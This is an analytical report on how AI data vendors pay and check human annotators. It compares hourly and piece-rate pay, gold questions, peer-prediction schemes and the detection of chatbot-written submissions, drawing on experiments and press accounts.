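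To compare workers who accepted different hourly wages, Herbst unexpectedly raised the pay of some who had accepted lower offers to $21 an hour before they started. At that pay, those who had accepted $1.20 to $3 typed sentences worth $5.65 an hour at the piece rate, while those who had accepted $10.80 or more typed $7.47 worth. A vendor that switched to a low hourly wage could therefore lose output both because its workers slowed down and because its fastest workers left.

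Some of the 6.4% shortfall may reflect more careful typing rather than slacking. Participants typed about 22 sentences on average and made an error in about four of them. Herbst's measure of output includes sentences with errors, so someone who slowed down to type more accurately would look less productive. But the piece rate paid only for correct sentences, which gave the workers on it a stronger financial reason to be accurate. Herbst's main results don't compare error rates under the two kinds of pay, so they can't show whether workers typed less because they were slacking or because they were taking more care.

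The task also lasted only five minutes, which left little time to get bored or start doing something else. Clients on Prolific can reject work, in which case the worker loses the payment and her rating suffers, so even the people on a fixed wage had a reason to keep typing.

### Bonuses and instructions

Experiments on labelling have mostly tested bonuses for accuracy, which is nearly the opposite of paying for speed. In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen, 2024), 307 people each looked at 100 photographs of building entrances and decided whether a wheelchair user would face a barrier.

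The researchers randomly assigned the instructions and the pay. One group got clear rules: no steps, a doorstep of at most two centimetres, and a handrail on any ramp. Another got a vague standard, that a wheelchair user should be able to enter without help. A third got an incomplete version of the rules. Half of each group could earn a £3 bonus on top of £4.50 if at least eight of ten randomly chosen answers were correct.

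| | Accuracy | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| Clear rules | 85.6% | 2.95 |
| Vague standard | 74.9% | 2.56 |
| With bonus | 80.1% | 3.14 |
| Without bonus | 78.2% | 2.47 |

Clear rules raised accuracy by nearly 11 points and added about 0.4 seconds per image. The bonus raised accuracy by about two points, added 0.7 seconds per image and cost extra money. Its effect was statistically clear only among people who had the full rules, since a bonus for accuracy can't help people much if they don't know what the buyer wants.

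The bonus was also a weaker incentive than it looks. An annotator who gets 78% of images right already has about a 62% chance of passing a ten-image check, and one who gets 80% right has about a 68% chance, so the extra two points of accuracy add less than 20 pence to the expected bonus.

The advantage of clear rules is somewhat overstated, because one of the researchers prepared the correct answers by applying the full rules, including the one about handrails. Annotators with the vague standard lost marks for breaking rules they hadn't been shown, even when their answer was a sensible reading of their own instructions. The gain is still useful to a company that knows exactly what it wants. It is less relevant to preference labels, where the buyer often wants a judgment that it couldn't write down as a rule.

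In a larger experiment, a bonus for accuracy did not make people more accurate. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The participants thought an AI system had extracted the figures, but the researchers had written them by hand and planted errors. Everyone earned £1.95, and half could win another 75 pence by finishing among the most accurate 10%.

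A typical participant had a one-in-ten chance of receiving 75 pence, worth 7.5 pence on average, so this was a weak test of whether money makes people more careful. Beck and colleagues also suspected that people were already trying their best. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those that required them to understand the reporting rules, which a bonus doesn't teach them during a task that takes a few minutes.

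The same experiment showed that a little unpaid work can change the labels. Participants who had to type in the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong marked fewer as wrong than the others did. They accepted more of the supposed AI's errors but also raised fewer false alarms, so their overall accuracy didn't suffer. A preference-label interface that required a written reason only for "much better" would presumably collect fewer of those marks.

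Among the earlier studies Beck and colleagues cite, some found that paying for performance increased workers' engagement and others found no effect. Higher fixed pay didn't consistently improve labels. They also cite Rastogi and colleagues (2022), who found that people rely more on an AI system's suggestion when they have less time to decide. This is the most direct evidence here of the risk of short target times, since Laux and colleagues set no time limit and Beck and colleagues didn't vary one.

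Extra time doesn't guarantee a better answer, however. In the emissions experiment, total time on its own had almost no correlation with accuracy. After the researchers adjusted for participants' backgrounds and attitudes to AI, people who took longer were more accurate and missed fewer errors, though they also rejected more correct figures. The slow workers probably included some who were reading closely and some who were confused.

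### Paying annotators by the hour

Vendors most often recommend hourly pay as the remedy. micro1 argues that paying per task encourages annotators to rush and discourages them from asking questions or rereading the instructions, while hourly pay encourages them to double-check. Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis supports this, but micro1 has a financial interest in the advice. Under the percentage fee it recommends, the vendor earns more when a project takes longer, whereas a vendor paid a fixed price per task benefits when annotators work faster.

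*A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* reports a year-long comparison at IBM of two groups who wrote conversations for testing chatbots that answer from a set of documents. Both groups invented connected series of questions, corrected the model's answers and marked the passages that supported them. The in-house annotators, who were paid hourly, spent more time on the task than the outside annotators, who were paid per conversation. The in-house group produced better conversations, but fewer of them and with less variety. This appears to be independent support for hourly pay, but the groups also differed in whether they worked in-house.

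The groups differed in more than pay. The in-house annotators worked for the same organisation as the researchers and could talk to them directly, while the outside group got all its instructions and feedback through a representative of the annotation company. The researchers attributed the gap in quality to the feedback. Someone who can ask what a confusing instruction means will probably write a better conversation under either form of pay, so the comparison can't show how much the hourly wage contributed.

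Whether hourly pay is worth its cost depends on how much people slow down and how much bad work it prevents. Suppose a label takes two hours at a piece-rate pace and costs $60, and the developer discards 10% of the labels. Each usable label then costs $66.67. If workers paid $30 an hour produce 6.4% less, as Herbst's hourly workers did, each label costs $64.10 before discards, and hourly pay is cheaper as long as the developer discards less than about 4%. If the gap were as large as at Safelite, each label would take 2.4 hours and cost $72. Hourly pay would then cost more even if every label were usable, and the developer would choose it only to avoid faults that its checks miss.

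An employer who pays by the hour also has to set a minimum pace. In Lazear's theory, a single minimum is always a compromise when workers differ, because it pushes the slowest harder than is efficient and lets the fastest work with little effort. In labelling, a target time that is comfortable for a quick reader may force a slower one to skip part of the answer, although her judgment might be just as good if she finished reading.

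micro1 recommends auditing annotators' hours against the average for each project. This would catch someone who leaves the clock running during lunch, but it also gives everyone a reason to stay near the average. If some annotators hide overtime, the recorded average is too low to begin with, and a careful worker who reports her time honestly looks slow. In the model, she would then take the level of care that the required pace leaves room for, and the hourly wage would have protected very little of it.

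Working from home makes this harder. Holmstrom and Milgrom predicted that employers would rely more on performance pay for people who work at home, because a fixed wage doesn't keep them focused on the work and the employer can't easily limit what else they do. Vendors can also use monitoring software to limit other activities, but they can't tell close reading from stalling in an activity log.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggested giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, with strong incentives only for the first. IBM did roughly this, paying outside annotators by the piece for conversations and having the hourly group do most of the reviewing. This division suits work that takes less time to review than to produce. It suits preference labels less well, because most of the time spent on a label goes into reading the two answers, and a reviewer has to read them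 again to check it.

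## Checks, hidden test questions and bonuses

Properly checking a preference label costs nearly as much as producing it, so vendors check only a sample of each worker's labels. They then base the worker's pay or access to more tasks on the result.

The checks start before any paid work, when a contractor reads the instructions, often in her own time, and takes a qualification test. In *Not a scam, but still not great*, an anonymous Glassdoor review, an Outlier worker suggests that people who sign up and never get tasks have either failed their assessments or lack the skills for any current project.

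On the project itself, the vendor mixes in gold questions and compares her labels with the stored answers. It may also give one task to several workers, or show her the same task twice to see whether her answers match. A reviewer reads some of her other work and scores it. Good results can bring a bonus or an invitation to a better project. If her results are bad, the vendor may refuse to pay for a task or remove her altogether. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that several contractors had lost their work this way.

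### What it takes to deter careless work

As an illustration, suppose a contractor can save 15 minutes on a task by choosing between the two answers at random. She can sell that time elsewhere at $20 an hour, so carelessness earns her $5. Five percent of the tasks are gold questions, and a random choice fails half of them. She fails a check on 2.5% of tasks, or one in 40, and by then she has gained $200 on average. To deter her, being caught must cost at least

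$5 ÷ (0.05 × 0.5) = $200.

Refusing to pay for the failed task is not nearly enough. If the task pays $10, the vendor would have to make every task a gold question before the loss of $10 outweighed the gain. Removing a worker from the project can cost her much more, depending on how long she expects it to last. If the project pays her $100 a week more than her next-best option and has ten weeks to run, removal costs her about $1,000. Removal costs her only $100 if she expects the project to end in a week, and almost nothing on the last day. With a week left, the vendor would need to double the share of gold questions to 10%.

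A worker who has lost a project within days, as Katya did, has little reason to count on ten more weeks of work. A long qualification test doesn't make the threat of removal much stronger either. Someone who has to spend five unpaid hours qualifying for another project would rather stay on this one, but if this one is about to end, she will have to spend those hours anyway.

A vendor could hold back $200 of each worker's pay until the project closed. Workers would have to trust the vendor to pay it, which is hard on platforms that have suspended accounts without paying for finished work. The $200 applies to someone who cares only about the money, and many people will read carefully whatever the penalty because they like to do the job properly.

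### What a company can learn from the labels

In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) worked out how many checks a company needs to judge a preference annotator. In their model, the annotator reads a task properly with probability *η* and otherwise picks an answer at random. The company wants *η* to be high but sees only her labels. It can't simply mark them right or wrong, because careful people disagree. It also can't judge her by how well the trained LLM performs, because the company mixes her labels with other people's and often with AI-generated data.

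It can ask an expert to label some of the same tasks. Suppose a share *p* of careful people prefer the more popular answer, and the expert is one of those people. The worker then agrees with the expert with probability

½ + 2*η*(*p* − ½)².

When opinion is closely divided, *p* is near ½ and the last term is close to zero, so a careful worker matches the expert barely more often than a guesser does.

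Liu and colleagues propose showing the worker some tasks twice. If a careful worker changes her mind 5% of the time, she matches her own earlier label with probability ½ + 0.45*η*, however divided other people are. A worker who reads everything properly would get these results:

| Careful people who prefer the popular answer | She matches the expert | She matches her own earlier label |
|---|---|---|
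| 95% | 90.5% | 95% |
| 80% | 68% | 95% |
| 60% | 52% | 95% |

Someone who always guesses scores 50% on either check. For the tasks in the bottom row, it would take nearly 7,000 comparisons with the expert to tell the two workers apart with a 5% risk of error each way, but only about ten repeated tasks.

Real datasets mix close and easy pairs. On three of the four that Liu and colleagues examined, an expert would need to check roughly 100 to 500 labels per worker. The fourth needed far fewer because most of its pairs had a clear winner. These figures are optimistic because they assume the checker knows exactly how opinion divides on each pair. If each worker produces 1,000 labels a week, a company that can afford this much checking could hire the experts to do the labelling instead, but the experts' labels would also need checking.

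The case for repeated tasks depends on careless people choosing at random. A worker who always picks the longer answer will repeat her earlier choice every time without reading either answer, and so will one who recognises the task and remembers what she chose. Liu and colleagues compared the methods by calculation, using assumed rates at which careful people change their minds, so the comparison can't show how many annotators take these shortcuts.

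### Why a better test doesn't guarantee more care

Once the company has a test, it can pay everyone a base amount and add a bonus for those who pass. More checks should make the bonus fairer by reducing the chance of failing a worker by mistake. That chance would fall exponentially with the number of checks if each worker's level of care were fixed and comfortably above the pass mark. Liu and colleagues proved that it falls far more slowly when workers adjust to the test.

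Suppose the bonus requires 80% of gold questions right. A worker who averages 90% has about a 96% chance of passing a test of 20 questions. With 100 questions, luck matters less, so she can slip to about 86% accuracy and keep the same chance of the bonus. With 1,000 questions, she can slip to about 82%. A more precise test therefore lets her work closer to the pass mark, so the company is always trying to judge close cases. It could raise the mark to keep her at 90%, but the mark would then be just below her usual score, and she would sometimes miss the bonus through bad luck.

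That bad luck costs the company money, because people who dislike risk want higher pay if part of it is uncertain. Liu and colleagues measured the loss against an ideal in which the company could see a worker's care directly. With *n* checks, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1 ÷ √(*n* log *n*) under an all-or-nothing bonus, and to 1 ÷ *n* if pay rises steadily with the share of checks passed. Increasing the checks from 100 to 10,000 would cut the loss about 14-fold under the bonus and 100-fold if pay rises steadily.

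*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai et al., 2025), by the same four researchers and Zhongze Cai, extends the result to a wider range of tests. It also gives a reason to keep the pass mark: a company can use it to hold workers close to a chosen level of care, which proportional pay doesn't guarantee.

### Choosing the hidden questions

According to Liu and colleagues, a good gold question looks like the rest of the work and has an answer that nearly every careful person would give. They suggest choosing the pairs on which a reward model is most confident, then having people screen them. On most of the six datasets they tried, the model's choice matched the existing label for more than 90% of the pairs in its most confident tenth. The labels in one of the six, UltraFeedback, came from GPT-4, so the agreement there was between two AI models.

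Both requirements are hard to meet at once. Pairs with an obvious winner are easier than most, so a worker can read just enough to catch them and guess at the rest. Using a reward model to choose these pairs also favours workers who agree with an existing model.

Liu and colleagues tested the idea on 90 people recruited through Prolific. Each person chose the safer answer in each of nine pairs of answers to risky requests, such as how to smuggle weapons across a border. Two of the nine pairs were checks, and the instructions warned that a check would look similar to the other questions. Everyone earned a base payment, and those who got both checks right earned a bonus of half that amount.

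For 45 people the checks were real gold questions. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added sentence telling them which response to select for the bonus. The researchers then compared accuracy on the other seven questions:

| Type of check | Accuracy of those who passed | Accuracy of those who failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real gold questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Questions with an added instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

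Workers who passed either check also did better work elsewhere, and the gap between those who passed and those who failed was wider for the gold questions. One likely reason is that the other check's added instruction named a response at random. Someone who compared the answers carefully but missed the instruction would choose the safer one and could fail.

However, the evidence that gold questions are the better check is weak. With seven questions each, one mistake moves a person's score by 14 points, and the four-point difference between the gaps could easily be chance. The experiment also doesn't show that gold questions make people more careful, because everyone faced checks and a bonus. The seven other questions also had fairly clear answers, so the results may not carry over to closely matched pairs.

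### Paying for speed only after a quality check

The annotators who completed office tasks for *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* could earn more by working fast, but only if their work passed inspection first. A senior expert checked each file, and an annotator whose file failed had to revise it and got no points for the task. Only then did the researchers compare the times of the two people on each task:

| Result | Points |
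|---|---|
| Both passed first time, in similar times | 1.5 each |
| Both passed first time, but one took more than 1.3 times as long | 2 for the faster, 1 for the slower |
| One had to revise | 0 for that person, 1.5 for the other |
| Both had to revise | 0 each |

When the times differed that much, a third person also did the task. The researchers added up the points each day. The top quarter of annotators whose work met the standard earned 1.5 times the base daily salary, and the next quarter earned 1.25 times.

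Suppose an annotator's careful work always passes and would tie with her partner's. By rushing, she can raise her score from 1.5 to 2, but she gets nothing if her work fails. Rushing therefore improves her average only if she fails less than a quarter of the time. In the deterrence example, a careless worker failed a check on only one task in 40, but here an expert looked at everything, which is affordable when a task takes more than two hours.

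Files that passed the expert's check still fell far short of good work. When the researchers later scored the best human file for each task with detailed software checks, the average was 27.8 out of 100, and 29% of the tasks scored zero. The scoring was deliberately strict, with a zero for any file that failed a basic usability check. But the researchers also acknowledge that it wasn't practical for the experts to check every detail. Annotators could still earn a speed bonus by saving time on whatever the expert was likely to miss, which is the multitask problem again on a smaller scale.

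### When the checks go wrong

A worker who can recognise gold questions will answer them carefully and rush the rest, and no penalty will deter her because she never fails a check. Checks are easy to spot when they contain an added instruction or when the same few questions are used repeatedly. If everyone on a project gets the same 20, one forum post can reveal them all. Liu and colleagues recommend using from a few tens to about a hundred, and warn that having too few leaves the system open to attack.

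Wrong stored answers also weaken deterrence. Suppose careful workers fail a fifth of the gold questions because the stored answer is mistaken or debatable. They then fail a check on 1% of tasks, compared with 2.5% for workers who guess. Carelessness adds only 1.5 percentage points to the risk, so the penalty in the example has to rise from $200 to $333. Careful workers would also be penalized, because each would expect to fail four checks in 400 tasks. If a worker can tell what the stored answer is, she does best to give it, even when it is wrong.

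A 20% failure rate is plausible if a vendor takes its gold answers from old labels without screening them. Liu and colleagues cite several studies that found noise above 20% in many preference datasets.

Reviewers can be careless too, particularly if they have target times of their own. Approving a label takes seconds, while rejecting one may mean writing an explanation, so a hurried reviewer would probably let more errors through, as people did in the emissions experiment when marking an error meant extra typing. Rewarding reviewers for the faults they find would push them towards rejecting good work.

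Workers often can't correct these mistakes. The Outlier worker on Glassdoor complained that there was no way to ask reviewers what they meant, and that one missed detail could ruin a rating with no chance to redo the task. Another anonymous Glassdoor review, *Deactivated without warning after being invited to a better project* (2026), describes a worker who had a 5/5 quality score and was invited to more advanced work, then was permanently deactivated for alleged policy violations. These accounts are one-sided, and people who have lost work have more reason to post them.

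If such removals are common, they weaken the threat that is supposed to keep people careful. A worker who expects to lose her account soon, however well she works, has less future income to protect, much like someone whose project is about to end.

### When there is no right answer to check against

Gold questions can't cover tasks on which careful people disagree. For those tasks, a vendor may instead compare workers' answers with one another and use agreement-based pay, where a worker's pay or continued access to work depends on whether their answers match those of other workers, a reviewer or a stored answer.

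Agreement is a poor measure of quality on such tasks. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a review of agreement measures, explains that high agreement shows only that people are consistent with one another. If two workers each pick the first answer 90% of the time without reading, they agree on 82% of tasks by chance. A common statistic, Cohen's kappa, corrects for this:

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

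These two workers would have a kappa of zero. But a high kappa can come from a shared shortcut, such as choosing the longer answer, as well as from careful agreement. James cites research suggesting that tight deadlines push people towards superficial judgments, which may raise agreement. A vendor that shortened its target time could see agreement go up and conclude that quality had improved.

Paying for agreement also gives people a reason to misreport their views. Suppose workers judge whether a model's answers are harmful, and honest workers flag 30% of them. A worker who finds an answer harmful takes her own reaction as some evidence of how others will react, so she expects 40% of her colleagues to flag it. If the vendor pays her $1 for matching a randomly chosen colleague, she can expect to earn 40 cents on average by flagging the answer, or 60 cents by hiding her minority judgment and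 calling it fine.

### Paying for honest disagreement

Economists and computer scientists have developed payment schemes, known as peer prediction, designed to make honesty the best choice even when nobody knows the right answer. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) describes several. One of them, the peer truth serum, pays more for matching a peer on a rare answer because it divides the reward by the share of answers that are the same. If 30% of answers are "harmful" and 70% are "fine", a $1 reward becomes $3.33 for a match on "harmful" and $1.43 for a match on "fine".

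| Her real view | Her report | Chance of a match | Average pay at $1 a match | Average pay under the peer truth serum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | Fine | 74% | $0.74 | $1.06 |
| Fine | Harmful | 26% | $0.26 | $0.86 |
| Harmful | Fine | 60% | $0.60 | $0.86 |
| Harmful | Harmful | 40% | $0.40 | $1.33 |

The worker now earns most by answering honestly, whichever view she holds, as long as her colleagues are honest. Another design, correlated agreement, rewards her for matching a colleague on the same question and penalises her when her answer matches the colleague's answer to a different question. Someone who always answers "fine" gets as many penalties as rewards and averages zero.

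Preference labels need a different payment because each pair of answers is a different question. Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, designed one that uses three answers to the same prompt, A, B and C. Suppose a worker compares A with B, one colleague compares C with B, and another compares C with A. If she prefers A, A is probably strong and B weak, so C should beat B more often than it beats A. When she reports A, she gains if the first colleague chose C over B and loses if the second chose C over A. When she reports B, the gain and loss are reversed.

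Chen and colleagues found that these payments favoured honest reports on existing data, including people's sushi preferences, even though the data didn't fit their assumptions perfectly. The method can need up to six times as many comparisons as the developer wanted, though some of the extra labels would be useful for training.

Peer prediction can reward people for agreeing with one another even when they haven't done the work. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) examines this weakness in students' grading of one another's essays. Students can see an essay's length and formatting at a glance, and if they all grade on those, their grades match without anyone reading the essays. The paper proves that a scheme based only on people's reports can't guarantee that careful, honest reports earn the highest reward, unless its designer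 knows in advance how careful judgments are distributed. Annotators who all preferred the longer answer could profit in the same way, without arranging it. People reported honestly in some earlier experiments, but in one they colluded on uninformative answers.

Bonuses with a pass mark can also discourage honest reporting. Under the peer truth serum, honest reporting gives the highest average score, but not always the best chance of a very high one. In the harmful-answer example, an honest worker gets the top payment of $3.33 on 12% of tasks, while someone who flags everything gets it on 30%. If the vendor gave a bonus only for that top score, flagging everything would be the better strategy. Zhang and colleagues show that a lottery can fix this if a higher score gives a better chance of winning a fixed prize. But the lottery adds luck to the payment, so earnings reflect careful work less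 clearly.

Gao and colleagues recommend a simpler scheme in which a trusted evaluator grades a random share of the work. Workers earn more for matching those grades and get a flat payment for everything else. To make honesty the better-paid choice, this scheme needed fewer trusted grades than the peer-prediction schemes they examined. They compared the number of grades without accounting for their cost, and *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) points out that one expert may cost much more than several ordinary workers.

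A trusted evaluator also helps only when a question has a right answer. If careful people split 60 to 40 on which of two answers is better, paying workers to match one expert teaches them that expert's taste. Peer prediction is meant for such tasks, but most versions assume that everyone starts with the same expectations about how others will answer. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which applies the method to AI models, calls this unrealistic assumption the biggest barrier to using it, and proves that a large and varied enough pool of participants can make up for differences in expectations. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) avoids payments, arguing that they are often impractical, and makes the training method harder for labellers to manipulate.

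## AI-written answers and false time reports

Workers who all paste the same question into the same chatbot can defeat peer prediction, because their answers match even though none of them has judged anything.

A worker can cheat a data vendor by presenting a chatbot's output as her own judgment. She can also bill for time she didn't work, let someone else use her account, or submit filler such as gibberish or random choices.

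### How each form of pay rewards cheating

Suppose a task takes three hours by hand and one hour with a chatbot. A worker would earn these amounts for each hour she actually worked:

| Form of pay | By hand | With a chatbot, true time recorded | With a chatbot, as much time billed as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 a task | $20 | $60 | $60 |
| $30 an hour, no cap (she bills three hours) | $30 | $30 | $90 |
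| $30 an hour, two-hour cap (she bills two hours) | $20 | $30 | $60 |

Under the piece rate, using the chatbot triples her hourly earnings, and she doesn't have to lie about her time. Filler would pay even better, since ten minutes of gibberish would earn $60 as long as nobody noticed. Under uncapped hourly pay, she has no financial reason to use a chatbot unless she also overstates her hours, though she might use one anyway because the work is tiring. With a cap, the third hour of working by hand is unpaid, so using the chatbot raises her hourly earnings by half even if she reports her time truthfully.

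Workers gain little by submitting filler when the reward is a prize for breaking a model, but they could use a chatbot to help write the attack. False identities can be profitable when some workers earn much more than others. Someone approved for a $50-an-hour project could let a friend work under her account, pay the friend $20 an hour, and keep the other $30.

### How often online workers use AI

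An early estimate of how many answers were AI-written comes from June 2023, about six months after the release of ChatGPT. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid workers on Mechanical Turk $1 to summarise a medical abstract, a task they chose partly because it is laborious for people and easy for chatbots. They then trained a classifier on older human summaries and new ones from ChatGPT. It classified 99% of test examples correctly and labelled 33% to 46% of the workers' summaries as AI-written, depending on the confidence threshold. They had only 46 summaries, so the true figure could have been between 20% and 61%.

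A month later, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, repeated the task with 168 people on Prolific and estimated the rate of language model use at about a third.

Later estimates vary widely. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) used language models as detectors and classed 31% of answers from studies after 2022 as AI-written. For *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), Xu and Malkin surveyed people on Prolific and Mechanical Turk about drones in the summer of 2025. They flagged anyone who admitted using AI, who copied survey text and pasted in outside text, or who pasted at least once for every open question. This flagged 8% of people on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk. Each group had about 50 people, so the Prolific figure represents four people.

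In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used it at least weekly. They matched these to the workers' 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026, so they didn't have to infer AI use from the answers. They used an AI model to classify whether each chat that overlapped with a submission had contributed to an answer. Its classifications agreed fairly well with human ones on 100 submissions (kappa = 0.76).

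| When and where | Task | Method | AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023, Mechanical Turk | 46 summaries | Trained classifier | 33–46% of summaries |
| July 2023, Prolific | 168 summaries | Trained classifier | 33–35% of summaries |
| Summer 2025, Prolific | Five-minute survey | Pasting and admissions | 8% of people |
| Summer 2025, Mechanical Turk | Five-minute survey | Pasting and admissions | 84% of people |
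| 2022–2026, Prolific | 712,930 submissions | Donated chat histories | 1% of submissions |

Much of the disagreement comes from counting different things. Of the workers Sehgal and colleagues observed, 68% had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but most did so rarely, and 5% of workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. The summary task was also unusually tempting to do with AI. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) found that 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers online had noticed AI use. That is compatible with only 1% of answers being AI-assisted, since a researcher who collects 300 answers should then expect about three assisted ones.

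The 1% figure is biased in both directions. It leaves out other AI services, which about three-quarters of the workers also used more than once a month. But it comes from weekly ChatGPT users, who probably use AI more than the average Prolific worker.

The rate could well be higher in alignment data. Sehgal and colleagues excluded tasks longer than two hours, which would leave out much rubric writing. They also found assistance more often on longer and better-paid tasks, and vendors' work is often both.

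### Cases in alignment data

Scale AI's work for Google is the best-known case of low-effort submissions. In 2025 Inc. magazine obtained internal documents about Bulba Experts, a programme that was supposed to employ specialists. Landymore summarises Inc.'s findings in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors submitted gibberish, false information and reasoning written by GPT. Former contractors said that many of them still got paid because Scale couldn't catch everyone, and that some who were caught came back through a VPN, which hides a user's location. A former manager at Remotasks, one of Scale's platforms, said nobody checked whether contributors had the degrees the client required, and recalled receiving 800 spammers at once.

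Scale told Inc. that the story was full of inaccuracies and that it had safeguards to remove spam before anything reached customers. The two accounts don't entirely conflict, since Scale could have paid for a lot of junk and still filtered most of it out. The documents are evidence of what contributors submitted, but they don't establish how much of it Google received.

The retail expert whose shrinking target times Dzieza described asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to make her prompt unanswerable. She then had another chatbot check whether the prompt sounded AI-written and, if so, make it sound more human. The shorter target gave her an obvious reason to look for help, but one person's account can't establish that it was the cause. Mercor's spokesperson told Dzieza that many workers' complaints came from expecting a full-time job rather than project work.

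Cox interviewed three contractors on OpenAI projects in 2026. One said colleagues used AI "all the time" and that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. That doesn't give a rate, since catching even 1% of the people on a 10,000-person project would mean a hundred removals. A second contractor, who lost the job over the "authenticity" of the work, admitted using AI and described wanting "a little boost". Mercor, which employed two of the three, said that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. OpenAI declined to comment.

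A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox about choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one to sabotage the training. Changing how contractors are paid would not remove that motive. Gold questions should take longer to catch someone who guesses than someone who always picks the worst answer, because a guesser gets half of them right.

### What a chatbot's label can't tell the developer

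A developer buys preference labels partly to find out where people disagree with its model. If a worker copies the label from a similar chatbot, the developer gets that chatbot's judgment, which it could have obtained more cheaply by querying the chatbot directly.

Copied labels also make it harder to correct mistakes by asking several people. Suppose three workers label each task and each has a 10% chance of choosing the worse answer. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong on only 2.8% of tasks. If all three copy a chatbot with the same 10% error rate, the majority is wrong on 10%, and the workers agree every time. Beck and colleagues cite research showing a milder version of this problem, in which annotators who start from a machine's suggestions make more systematic errors, while the errors of people working alone are more random.

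Press coverage of these cases often mentions model collapse, the gradual degradation of models trained on AI-generated text. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026) points out that Cox's reporting doesn't prove this has happened to OpenAI's models.

AI help doesn't always make the data worse. In the Prolific experiment by Veselovsky and colleagues, AI-written summaries kept 40% of the important keywords, compared with 31% for human ones. The AI-written summaries were also much more alike. A developer that wanted accurate summaries would have done better with the AI-written ones, but a researcher studying how people summarise could not have used them.

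The same distinction applies to alignment work. Using AI to look up a regulation before grading a legal answer may well improve the grading, as long as the worker checks the source. Using it to fix a comment's grammar probably doesn't change the judgment behind the comment. The retail expert's prompt is a harder case. If the developer's model failed on it, the developer got a usable stumper, but prompts suggested by chatbots may cover a narrower range of failures than an expert would find.

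Some projects plan for AI help. The guidelines for the human annotators of *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a set of reward models, covered using language models and web search. The developers then had AI models label more pairs, using the same guidelines and up to eight labelled examples. The developers knew which process produced each label, so they could treat the two kinds differently.

However, the AI's answer still influences workers who are allowed to use it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that crowd workers labelling deliberately ambiguous material anchored on a model's suggestions. In the emissions experiment, Beck and colleagues found that people sceptical of AI caught more of the planted errors, while those who favoured automation relied too much on the AI.

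### Bans and requests

Asking people not to use AI modestly reduces their use of it and may have a larger effect on whether they admit it. In a second experiment with 720 people, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 27.6% used AI when there were no restrictions and 24% when the instructions directly asked them not to. The share who admitted using it fell from 15.8% to 3%. Combining the request with an obstacle, such as showing the abstract as an image so that people couldn't copy the text, lowered estimated use to about 16%.

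But when the instructions forbade AI, summaries that the classifier judged to be human kept fewer of the important keywords.

Xu and Malkin asked 50 Prolific workers to avoid AI and flagged none of them for using it. They flagged four of another 50 who got no such request, but a difference that small could be chance.

A ban on AI deters little if the buyer pays anyway. Sehgal and colleagues found 60 AI-assisted submissions with a payment decision in studies whose instructions clearly prohibited AI, and the researchers running those studies had approved every one. Mercor's policy of immediate removal is a stronger deterrent, but it also does much more harm to a worker who is falsely accused.

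### Keystrokes and screens

Records of copying and pasting are probably the most useful evidence of AI use in written answers, but they miss anyone who retypes a chatbot's answer and could wrongly implicate someone who drafts in another program. They help little with preference labels, because a worker can read a chatbot's choice and click the same one. About half of the assisted submissions in Sehgal and colleagues' data involved choices, ratings or other short fixed answers, which Prolific's AI detector doesn't screen.

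Xu and Malkin tried blocking the paste function on Mechanical Turk, with mixed results. They estimated that at least 27.5% of people may still have used AI, while 29% gave worthless answers, such as "yes" to an open question. Keystroke data was missing from 14% of responses, which suggests that some people had disabled the tracking code.

Screen tracking covers more, but a worker can switch it off, as the retail expert did, or consult a chatbot on her phone. A vendor that responds with closer surveillance will also flag more honest pauses, and the workers Dzieza interviewed already resented having to account for every minute.

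### Detectors and false accusations

Text detectors have a problem with rare behaviour. Suppose a detector catches 80% of AI-written answers and wrongly flags 2% of human ones. For 10,000 answers, the results would depend heavily on how common AI use is:

| Share of answers written by AI | AI answers flagged | Human answers flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 | 198 | 71% |
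| 30% | 2,400 | 140 | 6% |

A vendor that assumes a third of its workers' answers are AI-written might trust a flag that is usually wrong. If each answer carried the same independent risk of a false flag, an honest worker who submits 100 answers would have an 87% chance of being falsely flagged at least once.

Cox obtained the reviewer instructions for an OpenAI project, which forbid detection tools because they "are not reliable". Reviewers look for repetitive words, overused dashes and very fast work instead. These signs can mislead too. Xu and Malkin had two people judge which answers looked AI-written, and for 17 participants their judgments conflicted with the evidence from pasting and admissions. The suspected AI users took a median of about ten minutes over the survey, against six for everyone else, though that difference could be due to chance. Yet nearly two-thirds of the researchers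 who told Velutharambath and colleagues they had seen AI use counted unusual speed as a sign of it.

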